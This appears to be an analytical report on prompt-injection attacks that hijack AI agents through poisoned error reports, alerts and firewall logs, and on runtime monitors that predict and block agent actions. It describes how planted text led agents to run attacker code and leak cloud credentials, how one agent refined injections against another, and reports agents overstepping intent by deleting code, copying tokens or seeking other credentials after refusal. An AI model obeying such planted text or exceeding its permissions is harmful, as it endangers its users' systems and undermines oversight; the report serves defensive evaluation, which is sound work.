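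The attack works only if the agent can both read the firewall's records and change the DNS settings. Jeff Brown, one of the advisers IANS quoted, sees that combination as the root of the problem. He lists many other places where outsiders can leave text, such as support tickets, fraud alerts and the mailboxes where staff forward suspicious emails. He also warns that if the agent was using an employee's login, the company may be unable to show who made the change, which is a serious matter for a bank or other regulated firm.

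Datadog, the second platform in the study, also has a key that companies put in their web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. The researchers used such a key to plant a false alert. Claude Code read the alert, ran the researchers' code and gave away the credentials for a cloud account. As with Sentry, the number of exposed keys doesn't show how many companies have an agent vulnerable to this attack.

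The new attack on Sentry involved two agents. Seer, Sentry's own AI agent for analysing errors, read the fake report and presented the planted fix as its own finding. A coding agent such as Cursor then trusted Seer and ran the code. This attack is hard to prevent by labelling outside text as untrusted, because the instruction that reaches the coding agent really does come from Sentry.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes another experiment, in which Tenet had one AI agent develop an attack against a second. Each refusal helped the attacking agent find wording that the target would accept. So an attacker doesn't need much patience or skill to refine a planted instruction.

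All the August results come from laboratory tests. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* warns against applying the success rate to every model or deployment. PointGuard AI sells competing protection and would gain from exaggerating the attack, which makes its caution more credible. Press reports give the rate as nine in ten or as 90%, without the number of attempts. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may behave differently.

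### Half of the Fortune 500?

Coker's article opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to ghostjacking. It also reports that 42% of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, so the claim of half seems to be the Datadog share, rounded up. But a company that uses Datadog is vulnerable only if it also connects an agent to Datadog, lets that agent act on what it reads, and leaves a key where outsiders can find it.

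Tenet looked for companies with a risky setup, at least for Cloudflare. According to SC Media, Tenet found 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible connection between Cloudflare and an agent, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Those six are 1.2% of the Fortune 500, while 42%, or about 210 companies, use Cloudflare.

Six is a minimum. The true number is probably higher, perhaps several times higher, because an outsider can't see most of what a company connects to its agents. The six are known only to have a setup that might be vulnerable. Coker writes that, of the 48 organisations, those known to use the setup include a technology company worth a trillion dollars, a global payments provider and a leading AI laboratory.

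Callahan also says that about 27% of the Fortune 1000 are exposed through Cloudflare's connection to agents. That would be about 270 companies, which is hard to reconcile with the count of 48 organisations of every size. The 27% may be another count of Cloudflare's customers. Tenet found the risky setup at six large companies.

### What the platforms replied

Tenet told Sentry about the fake error reports on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to Tenet, Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible". By 12 June, Sentry had added a filter, but it blocks only the specific text from Tenet's tests, so an attacker who words the report differently would get past it.

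The quotation became public through Tenet, which benefits if the platforms look helpless. TechSpective changed it to "technically indefensible", which sounds like an admission of guilt. Sentry more likely meant that it has no technical way to defend against the attack, which is largely right. It has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, because that is where the errors happen, and an error report can contain almost any text. Sentry could defeat this particular disguise by making it harder to write a report that looks like Sentry's own advice, but it couldn't stop a model from treating a well-written report as genuine. VPN Central says that Sentry left the fix to the companies that make the models.

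Six days is also short notice, since security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Tenet could argue that waiting was pointless once Sentry had declined to fix the cause, and that users needed to know. But publishing early put the research in the news just before Tenet's launch.

Tenet reported the August attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June, which gave them roughly two months. It said in a press statement that everything had been reported and, "where fixable, fixed before this talk". It added that the platforms acknowledge they can't close the gap at their end. This is again Tenet's account of the platforms' position, and Cloudflare or Datadog might describe it differently. Cloudflare could object that its firewall worked, since it blocked the request and recorded it accurately.

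The researchers also found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application that could leak private data, and Anthropic fixed it before the talk.

### A new attack or a new name?

The idea behind agentjacking, which Tenet calls "a new class of attack", dates from at least February 2023, when Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They argued that it could have much the same effect as running an attacker's code. Since then, agents with access to a developer's computer have made it possible for an injected prompt to actually run that code.

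Later attacks were even more like Tenet's. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs posted a malicious bug report on GitHub and got an agent, connected through GitHub's MCP server, to leak private code. The hijack of Cline's sorting agent in February 2026, by a real attacker, also began with a bug report. Attacks through logs aren't new either. Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021, let outsiders take over servers by getting a certain kind of text recorded in a log.

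Tenet uses the term "agentjacking" broadly. In a sales sheet circulating by March 2026, it defined agentjacking as planting instructions in an email, a customer record or a document store, an attack already known as indirect prompt injection. The June study then applied the term to error reports, and several publications treated it as a new discovery.

Sternberg argues that the attack is new because of how it looks to the agent. He told TechSpective that people imagine somebody typing "forget your instructions" into a chat window, whereas the version that works resembles a diagnostic step the agent was already inclined to trust. TechSpective agrees that this is a different kind of failure from the one security teams have spent two years preparing for. That may well be true for many teams, and a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would probably miss the attack. But a better disguise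 makes the attack more dangerous without putting it in a new class, because Greshake and colleagues never required the planted text to be crude.

The June post makes a more modest and more convincing claim. Tenet says there that the innovation is "not a novel exploit" but how easily, and on what scale, agents can be hijacked. The field test supports the claim about ease, since Tenet needed only a public key and a fake report to get code running at real companies. The ghostjacking study adds two useful variations. In one, a firewall delivers the attack by blocking it, and in the other, an agent passes on a stranger's instruction as its own advice.

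The label matters to a company deciding what to buy. If this is indirect prompt injection, the precautions people already recommend, such as restricting an agent's permissions, still apply. A new class of attack would suggest that they don't, and that only a new kind of product would work.

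## How does Tenet's product decide to stop an agent?

Tenet's software compares an agent's assigned task with what the agent is trying to do, predicts the result, and blocks the action if that result looks harmful. Public accounts of the product don't explain how the prediction works, and they differ on how often the software makes predictions.

### Why other security tools miss a hijack

Most large companies already run several kinds of security software, which watch laptops and servers for programs that behave like malware, check which account is logging in and what it may do, and inspect web traffic. A hijacked agent shows few of the signs these tools check for, because it is a familiar program using a valid account to contact an approved service. Tenet calls such a series of permitted steps an "Authorized Intent Chain", according to Hackread.

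IANS and OpenAI both recommend giving each agent its own identity. That would show which agent acted, but not whether a stranger was directing it.

In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed standard for software that checks agents' actions, Errico (2026) argues that existing tools lack context. When an agent that has read the customer database emails the contents to an outsider, a monitoring system may record only an "API call", a request from one program to another. The company may allow the agent both to read the database and to send email, so a system can identify the leak only by comparing the whole sequence of actions with what the user wanted.

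Some companies have no record of the sequence. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a software company that gave hundreds of its developers a coding agent, then realised it had no log of what the agent did. The company attached a 280-line script to the agent's "hooks", the points where an agent's software lets outside code run. The script has since logged over 13 million tool-call events from more than 1,100 machines. Recording what agents do can be fairly easy, but it is harder to decide, within a fraction of a second, which of millions of actions to stop.

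Older security companies are also catching up. CrowdStrike, best known for protecting laptops and servers, now advertises a product that combines information from the operating system, the network and the agent. Tenet claims in its sales sheet that device security "sees processes" and nothing of what an agent does, but this is becoming less true.

### From finding an agent to blocking it

The fullest public description of Tenet's product is in CybersecTools, a directory of security software, whose entry probably relies on Tenet's own marketing. The product first looks for agents using traffic "metadata", which usually means records of which machines contact which services, without the contents. It maps the agents, their MCP connections and their tools, and produces a risk assessment in about three hours. It presumably recognizes an agent by its repeated contact with a model provider, so an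 agent whose model runs on the same machine would be harder to find.

The next step uses a sensor that Tenet calls the Guardian Agent. SecurityWeek reports that it monitors the operating system, the network and API calls, and the model's reasoning at the same time. Tenet says in its sales sheet that the sensor runs "inside the agent process", meaning that it is part of the agent's own software.

The product then links these records. If a model writes that it will run some tests, requests a command, and the command opens a file of passwords, all three belong to one event. Ten months before Tenet's launch, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AgentSight* that existing tools could observe either an agent's intentions or its low-level actions, but could not connect them.

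The model's reasoning is the least reliable of these records because a hijacked agent may present the attacker's instruction as its own idea. Errico treats the model and its output as untrusted for similar reasons.

Next, according to CybersecTools, Agent-side Simulation uses models running on the customer's own device to simulate where an action leads before it executes. This could mean predicting what the agent will ask for next or how the current action will affect the systems it touches. Tenet has described it both ways, with "likely next actions" in its launch announcement and "we simulate the outcome" in its sales sheet, and the product may do both. These are different problems, because an agent's next request can vary from one run to the next, while the effect of deleting a database table is easy to predict.

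It is also unclear which actions the product simulates. SecurityWeek says the simulation starts when the sensor flags something suspicious, but CybersecTools says the product evaluates "every agent action". Both could be right if a quick check covers everything and a slower simulation covers only what the check flags. That would be sensible, since most of what an agent does is trivial. But the simulation would then miss any attack that the check didn't flag, and Tenet's own attacks worked because they looked routine.

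Tenet says that if the predicted result is harmful, its "kill switch" cuts off the agent's access within milliseconds and the product records why. According to CybersecTools, the product also monitors risks continuously and tests a customer's agents with automated attacks while developers are still building them. For those tests, Tenet draws on its own attack research and on honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract real attackers.

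### An example: the unfamiliar package

In this invented example, a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to fix an error on the checkout page. The agent reads an error report written by an attacker, which recommends a package called cart-session-repair that the attacker also wrote. The agent then asks to install the package.

| Where the information comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|
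| Account system | The developer's account, which may install packages |
| Device security | A known coding tool starting the usual installer |
| Web filter | An encrypted connection to a popular package library |
| The agent's reasoning | The package should fix the checkout error |
| The agent's tool calls | A report fetched, then a request to install a package |
| All of these, linked | The package's name came from a report that a stranger could have written |

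Only the linked record gives much cause for concern, and it doesn't prove anything, because developers often install unfamiliar packages and one might well appear in a genuine error report.

Many packages run a script as soon as someone installs them, so a good prediction would have to judge what this package's script will do, which the install command doesn't reveal. Tenet could download the package and inspect it, or run it in a sandbox, but CybersecTools says the simulation works without sandboxes. The product may therefore have to rely on circumstantial evidence, for example that the package is two days old, almost nobody uses it, and the developer's laptop holds keys to the live payment system. A legitimate package from a small developer could look much the same.

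If the product allows the installation, the script then opens the file of keys and contacts an unknown address, which gives the product a second chance to stop the agent. Many simpler tools would miss this. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source software, explains that Prempti, a tool for checking coding agents, intercepts the command that starts a program but doesn't monitor what the program then does. Another open-source tool, CloneGuard, can block an agent that reads a file of secrets and then tries to send the contents away. But in this case the script does both, and the agent itself only requests an installation.

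Tenet's sensor could do better if it monitors the operating system as described, because it could connect the script's behaviour to the installation and stop the keys from being sent out. This would rely on observing an attack already under way, with little prediction, and may be the more reliable protection.

If the product did block the installation, a useful trace might read:

> The installation of cart-session-repair was blocked. The agent's task was to fix a checkout error, and it got the package name from an error report that outsiders can write. The package is two days old and runs a script on installation. This laptop holds keys to the live payment system, and the predicted result of the installation is theft of those keys.

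The developer could check everything in this trace except the prediction. Since the script never ran, somebody would have to inspect the package to find out whether the product had stopped an attack or a repair. A trace with only a risk score would be much less helpful. A model may also write a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its decision. This problem doesn't arise when a fixed rule blocks the action and the trace can include that rule.

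### The patent and the performance figures

"Patent-pending" means only that Tenet has filed an application. No published application seems to exist yet, but that isn't suspicious, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing. Even one filed in May 2025, when Startupim says Tenet began, would not normally be published until around November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the founders' DEF CON talk in August covers attacks and general precautions, not how the product works.

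Tenet claims in its sales sheet a "p95 latency" of what appears to be under 30 milliseconds, which would mean that 95% of measured delays were shorter than that. It doesn't say what it measured, on what kind of machine, or how many times. The figure may not cover simulation. Even if it does, if the product simulates fewer than one action in twenty, every simulation could take several seconds and the p95 latency could still be under 30 milliseconds.

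Errico estimates that software can check an action against fixed rules in under a millisecond, but that comparing its meaning with the user's request may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Thirty milliseconds is therefore plausible for a quick check, though ambitious if the product has to simulate several steps. CybersecTools says the product evaluates actions "without introducing latency", which can't be literally true if the action has to wait for a decision. A short delay would hardly matter, though, because the agent's model often takes seconds to produce its next request.

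xaidr, a small open-source scanner, shows how a seller could make such claims easier to check. Its developers report a median delay of 0.43 milliseconds and a p95 of 0.57. They also report that the scanner flagged none of 74 harmless commands, and they supply a script for rerunning their accuracy tests. The scanner does a much simpler job than Tenet's product, so the comparison says nothing about which is better.

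Tenet's claim of 24 million "users protected in production" is even harder to interpret. Even if it counts everyone who uses the customers' software, as BriefGlance's *The Ghosts in the Code* (2026) also assumes, Tenet doesn't say whether those people ever deal with an agent, or whether its product blocked actions or only monitored them. One customer with a popular app could account for nearly all of the 24 million.

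CybersecTools also calls the product "aligned" with the AARM standard. Errico proposed the standard and a working group now develops it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group*. Under Errico's rules, a product may be called "AARM-compliant" only if it meets all six core requirements. One requirement is to keep a signed record of every action, including those the product allows. Another is to be able to allow, block, or change an action, ask a person, or wait for more information. Tenet's product may meet both requirements, but calling it "aligned" doesn't commit the company to meeting either.

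### Where to put the sensor

Tenet could have built a gateway, a checkpoint on the network between agents and their tools. Gateways are easier to install because a company doesn't have to change its agents, and agents can't get around one if the network sends all their traffic through it. But a gateway for MCP checks only requests that use MCP, so it would miss a command that an agent runs directly on a developer's laptop, such as the installation in the example. It also has no access to the user's original request unless another program provides it.

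Code inside the agent's software has access to the user's request and the model's reasoning, but Errico rates it as easier to bypass because an agent may reach a tool by a route the code doesn't cover. Monitoring in the kernel, the core of the operating system, is the hardest to evade. It records events such as opening a file or making a connection, but not why they happened.

Tenet appears to combine code inside the agent with monitoring of the operating system, which makes sense because each makes up for the other's weakness. However, customers have to install and update software wherever their agents run. Help Net Security's *Open-source tool Sage puts a security layer between AI agents* describes a lighter approach that uses the hooks coding agents already provide, but such a tool depends on the agents' makers to keep those hooks working.

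Sensors and gateways are little use when an agent runs entirely on another company's servers, as ChatGPT does. Customers can then check the agent's actions before they run only if the provider allows it. CybersecTools says that Tenet covers coding environments, cloud infrastructure and customer-facing agents, but doesn't mention this case. A company that rents its AI office assistant from a software provider would need to ask Tenet about it before buying.

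### Prediction, rules and the cost of a mistake

SecurityWeek describes Tenet's method as "not a rule based activity". Fixed rules are fast and easy to test, and they suit actions that should never happen, such as deleting the live customer database, but somebody has to think of each danger beforehand. Some products instead learn what normal behaviour looks like and block departures from it. SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026) describes one that learns from more than a billion events a day. This approach should work best for agents that do much the same thing every day, unlike coding agents.

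Errico suggests another way to notice that an agent has strayed from its task. Software turns the user's request, *r*, and the agent's action, *a*, into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then calculates a distance:

*d* = 1 − cosine(*r*, *a*)

The distance is close to zero when the meanings are similar and grows as they differ more. An agent that starts out preparing for a sales meeting and ends up reading confidential strategy papers should get a high score. But "fix the checkout error" and "install the checkout repair package" are close in meaning, so a well-disguised attack might score as low as legitimate work.

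Prediction could in principle stop attacks like this, and others that no rule covers. But if Tenet's predictor is a language model that reads the planted text, the wording that fooled the agent might also fool the predictor. Tenet's researchers have used one AI agent to find wording that another would accept. An attacker who got hold of Tenet's software could use the same method against the predictor, and running the models on customers' devices may make that easier.

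A false alarm also does more harm when a product blocks actions than when it only sends alerts, because it can stop useful work rather than waste a few minutes of somebody's time. If a product had checked all of Elastic's 13 million tool calls and wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would have interrupted work 13,000 times, or about 12 times per machine. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage, for example by leaving half of a company's records in an old database and half in a new one. And if the product blocks one action but leaves the agent running, the agent may look for another way to do it. Errico describes agents that respond to a refusal by searching for other credentials.

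A company can have a person decide instead. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Tenet recommends human approval before an agent runs any command, as a precaution against ghostjacking. But an agent can take hundreds of actions a minute, and Errico warns that people who face too many requests start approving them without looking. Asking only about doubtful actions that could do serious harm would be more practical, but the product would then have to be good at recognising which actions are doubtful.

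### What the sensor itself can read

Tenet's sensor needs access to much of what an attacker would want, including users' requests, the documents and messages that agents read, and possibly passwords and access keys. Tenet's legal-sector customer may handle documents that it must keep confidential. Running the prediction models on the customer's device should reduce how much data has to leave it. But CybersecTools describes the deployment as "hybrid", which usually means that part of the product runs in the cloud, and says the product can reconstruct complete agent sessions. Buyers would need to know where Tenet stores those sessions, who can read them and how soon it deletes them.

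An attacker who took control of the sensor could read this material, switch off the protection, or feed the predictor false information. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that AI systems that rely on data from the kernel will base their decisions on false information if an attacker has tampered with that data. Errico calls the checking system a high-value target and says compromising it would undermine all its guarantees.

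After even an ordinary crash, the agents either stop working until the sensor recovers or carry on without protection. Errico's standard forbids carrying on unprotected, but a company whose agents serve customers around the clock might prefer to take the risk. Public descriptions of Tenet's product don't specify which happens.

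## Is there evidence that predicting an agent's actions prevents harm?

In laboratory tests, software that checks an agent's actions before they run prevents harm, though it usually also stops the agent from finishing some of its work. It is less clear how much prediction adds to the check. Nobody outside Tenet seems to have published a test of its product, so the only evidence about the product is the company's account of two unnamed customers.

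### Tenet's two customers

Tenet Security says its product blocked more than ten attempted attacks in six months at its legal-sector customer. Tenet doesn't say how many harmless actions the product blocked or how many attacks got through, which it may not know. There is also no comparison group. A similar company without the product might have faced the same attempts and suffered no damage, since models ignore many planted instructions and companies have other defences. The only attack Tenet identifies is cross-site scripting, which web application firewalls have blocked for years.

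The number is also hard to judge without knowing what kind of company this is. Ten attempts would be very few for a software company whose agents read strangers' text all day, but a lot for a law firm whose agents only handle internal documents.

Tenet found the runaway agent at the Fortune 1000 company "before it could be scaled more broadly", but after it had wasted tens of thousands of dollars. This may have prevented a bigger loss, but the product detected existing waste, so the case isn't evidence that it can predict an agent's actions.

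TechSpective describes the cases as anecdotes that are useful as a starting point, which seems fair. Tenet could learn much more if the product only monitored some of a customer's agents while blocking actions by others, and someone outside the company then reviewed a sample of its decisions in both groups.

### Asking a model what happens next

The idea of simulating an agent's actions is older than Tenet. ToolEmu, a research project from 2023, used a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so that developers could watch the agent misbehave without affecting real systems. According to *AgentSpec* (2025), a paper on rule-based protection, ToolEmu's benchmark had 36 toolkits and 144 test cases. ToolEmu was for testing agents in advance, but researchers have since applied the idea to agents in use, with a "world model" that predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings.

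*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the published system that sounds most like Tenet's. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts the action's immediate effect on the screen and its longer-term effect on the task, then compares both with written safety policies. If the risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose a different action. In one example, an agent setting up a Python project proposes to change the version of Python that the whole computer uses. That would get the project running but break other programs that need the old version.

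Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with an agent built on GPT-4o. On WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in web pages, the agent followed the safety policies in 97.6% of tasks, up from 54.8% without protection. It also completed 97.6% of its tasks, up from 63.1%, presumably because the planted instructions no longer diverted it.

Most of that improvement didn't require prediction, though. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system that checks the agent's output against policies without forecasting consequences, reached 92.9% compliance. A general safety warning in the agent's instructions also raised compliance considerably, but only to 77.4%. Tenet's own test of warnings lacked this kind of comparison.

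Prediction looked more useful on OS-Harm, which consists of office and programming tasks. The warning raised compliance from 87% to 95% but made the agent so cautious that it completed only 16% of its tasks, down from 22%. SafePred reached 99% compliance and 35% completion. In a separate test on recorded actions, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. SafePred also roughly tripled the average delay, from 78.5 to 232.6 (probably seconds per task, though the paper doesn't give a unit). HarmonyGuard was just as slow.

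SafePred did far worse when *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four other benchmarks. It caught 15% to 38% of the dangerous runs, and each check took 7 to 19 seconds. Lin and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they counted alarms, whereas Chen and colleagues measured whether the agent ended up behaving safely. But the gap is so large that a good score on one benchmark doesn't show how well a predictor will do on others.

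DreamGuard itself is much faster. A small neural network keeps a running numerical summary of what the agent has done, predicts how the next action would change that summary, and estimates the risk from the result. A check takes 25 milliseconds on average, so Tenet's figure of under 30 milliseconds could conceivably include some kind of simulation. But DreamGuard uses a language model with four billion parameters to encode the text, and that model would probably run more slowly on an ordinary laptop.

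DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which danger builds up over several steps, but which also supplied DreamGuard's training data. It caught 96.3% of the dangerous runs there and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, it caught 76.9% and raised false alarms on 29.4%. AgentDoG, a system that mainly judges the current action, caught almost as many on AgentDojo (76.6%) with fewer false alarms (19.6%). On a third benchmark, which also covers attacks through planted text, DreamGuard caught 74.2% and AgentDoG only 25.3%. So prediction has no consistent advantage against the kind of attack that Tenet publicises.

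### How strict to be

*ProbGuard*, a study by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), shows the trade-off between safety and useful work most clearly, because a single number sets how strict their system is. They record how an agent behaves and reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They then count how often one situation leads to another. In their example, 31 of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen ended with the stove on, a probability of about 17%.

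These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next situation depends only on the current one. From it, the system calculates *P*, the probability that the agent will never reach a situation marked as unsafe, and intervenes if

*P* < *θ*

where *θ* is the strictness the user has chosen. At 0.9, the system steps in unless it is at least 90% confident that the agent will stay safe.

In simulated household tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe 40.6% of the time and completed 59.4% of its tasks. When the system stopped the agent at a strictness of 0.9, unsafe outcomes fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. The system balanced safety and completion better when it explained the danger and let the agent try again, with 14.1% unsafe outcomes and 47.7% completion. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds with the probabilities calculated in advance.

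Wang and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator. It raised false alarms on none of the safe drives at a strictness setting of 0.3, on 75% of them at 0.5, and on all of them at 0.7. The 0.3 setting gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning of a traffic violation or collision, but less than a second in three of the seven scenarios.

A stove and a kitchen are easy to describe in yes-or-no facts. A coding agent encounters far more varied situations, and somebody would have to decide in advance which facts about those situations matter.

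### Whether the forecast does the work

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether forecasts are what makes protected agents safer. The researchers ran the same agents without forecasts, with forecasts the agents could choose to consult, and with forecasts that could block an action. The table compares the first and last setups on digital office work, with all scores out of 100.

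| Agent's model | Safety score, without forecasts and with blocking | Task completion, without forecasts and with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 83.6, 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 85.7, 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |

Blocking made all four agents safer at office work, a more encouraging result than the paper's title suggests. Most of the disappointing results came from simulated household tasks. The share of those tasks that an agent completed safely rose from 20.4% to 33.0% with Gemini but fell with the other three models, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. Blocking also multiplied the number of tokens per task by about six in office work and three in household tasks.

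Optional forecasts helped little. Agents consulted them in fewer than half of the office tasks, and two of the four agents became less safe. Some treated a forecast of no risk as permission to go ahead without checking anything themselves.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts given to the Qwen agent. When they kept each verdict but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text, the safety score rose another 3.5 points and completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, so that the system tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, the safety score reached 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent can therefore score well on safety because it does very little, even when the forecasts are wrong.

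A count of blocked attacks, such as the one Tenet gives for its legal-sector customer, can't show that a predictor works, because a product that blocked actions at random would also stop some attacks. We would also need to know how much legitimate work the predictor stopped.

In another variation, the researchers replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a separate copy of the system. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. A sandbox would therefore have added little here, which is mildly encouraging for Tenet, whose product reportedly simulates actions without one. But the result also suggests that better forecasts of the next step wouldn't have helped much. The remaining violations came later in the task, after each action had passed its own check.

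### Simpler checks

Prediction should also be compared with rules, which can add very little overhead. In *AgentSpec*, hand-written rules prevented every hazardous household task that the agent would otherwise have carried out. Completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, and checking a rule took a few milliseconds. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that rules written in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, stopped every action they prohibited. The agents completed 70.9% of their tasks with the rules and 72.7% without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Rules do well in such tests partly because the people writing them know what the dangers are. Prediction should be most useful for dangers that nobody has thought of, which are hard to include in a benchmark.

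*AgentGuard* (2026) describes guardrails for coding agents, learned from earlier runs that went wrong. Reviewers examined 300 runs and found that the guardrails made the agent safer in 129 and did harm in 32. Most of the harm was lost work, but in seven runs the guardrails made the agent less safe.

The most relevant evidence from everyday use comes from "auto mode", a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic had logged incidents in which its agents deleted branches of code, copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. The agents had taken more initiative than the user wanted, and no attacker was involved. In auto mode, a second model examines a proposed action before it runs and judges whether it is dangerous and outside what the user intended.

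Backslash Security reports Anthropic's error rates for this checker, which blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped. The first figure comes from 10,000 real requests, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review*, but the second comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

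Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the feature matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Manual review is a weak baseline, because people approve about 93% of what an agent asks to do. Anthropic, like Tenet, is reporting on its own product, but its figures cover false alarms as well as misses and include a comparison group. Tenet could publish the same kinds of figures for its product.

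### Ten harmful actions in a million

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds excellent. Whether it is depends on how rare harmful actions are.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a large company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A detector blocks 95% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it blocks 9.5 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the actions it blocks are harmful.

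The general formula, which Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, also use, is

share of blocks that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *c* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The next table keeps the invented company and the 95% catch rate, and changes only the false-alarm rate.

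| False-alarm rate | Harmless actions blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5%, as in the test by Chen and colleagues | 45,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.4%, as with Anthropic's checker | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

For half of its blocks to be correct, the detector could wrongly block only about one in 100,000 harmless actions. None of the studies above comes close to that rate, and most are too small to measure it.

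The problem of false alerts is hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. They then calculated that one of their own detectors, which reviews an agent's session after it has finished, would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one at a company where 2% of sessions are hijacked.

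*StepShield* (2026) gives a more favourable example. Its best detector, a language model, caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. In its test set, where 8.1% of the cases were rogue, about 60% of the alerts would be right. If only one case in a thousand were rogue, less than 2% of the alerts would be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, assumes a misconduct rate of 8%. It requires a model to predict at least three quarters of the misconduct and to be right in at least 70% of its warnings, and no model met both requirements.

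A product that is usually wrong when it blocks something can still be worth having. In the invented company, the detector interrupts harmless work about 105 times for each harmful action it stops. If each interruption costs $20 in staff time, stopping one harmful action costs about $2,100. That is a good price for preventing the theft of a key to the company's cloud account, but too much if most of the harm would have been minor. An interruption may also cost much less than $20. When auto mode blocks something, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue, and it goes back to asking the user about everything only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

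A company can also have the detector check fewer actions. Suppose that simple rules could clear 990,000 of the million actions as harmless, such as reading a public web page, without clearing any of the ten harmful ones. With the same 0.1% false-alarm rate, the detector would then block about ten harmless actions a day instead of 1,000, and nearly half of its blocks would be right. Lowering the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would have the same effect. But it is difficult to write rules that clear no harmful actions, because Tenet's own attacks succeeded by making a harmful action look routine.

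The false alarms wouldn't be spread evenly either. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of software that checks each step an agent takes, sorted 307 false alarms by cause. Legitimate uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6%. In another 25.7%, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. Interruptions are therefore most likely for people whose agents do important work with sensitive tools, which is presumably the work a company would buy protection for.

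All these calculations assume that the detector's catch rate is the same in use as in testing. Defences tested on a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them, and only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included such attackers.

### Looking several steps ahead

Tenet says its product predicts an agent's likely next actions, but doesn't say how many. Each additional step makes a forecast less reliable. If a predictor is right about each step 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and ten in a row 60% of the time. Real errors aren't independent. A wrong guess about the second step can make its predictions of the third and fourth irrelevant, though sometimes an agent reaches the predicted result by another route.

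For this reason, Chen and colleagues designed SafePred to avoid step-by-step forecasts. It predicts the next screen, then assesses in general terms where the action is leading. Zhao and colleagues tested both approaches and found that several models missed many more risks beyond the first step. The models' overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most steps are harmless, so even a predictor that labels every step harmless will usually be right.

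False alarms also add up over a task. If a product wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and we again assume the errors are independent, a task of 50 actions has an 18% chance of at least one interruption. At an error rate of 4.5%, the chance is 90%.

However, long forecasts may not be necessary. A product that checks every action can make a new prediction each time, based on what the agent has actually done, so errors accumulate only over the steps it looks ahead. It also has a last chance to catch a harmful action just before it happens, when it has to predict only one step. Looking further ahead is mainly useful if the earlier steps also cause damage or are hard to undo.

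Even when harm builds up gradually, the product may need a record of an agent's earlier actions more than a prediction of its next ones. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Creating a link is routine, and only the earlier steps make it dangerous here. When they removed the prediction step from DreamGuard, false alarms on one benchmark rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, so predicting a single step ahead did help. When they removed the running summary of earlier steps, false alarms rose to 73.7%.

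## What other defences exist, and who is responsible for them?

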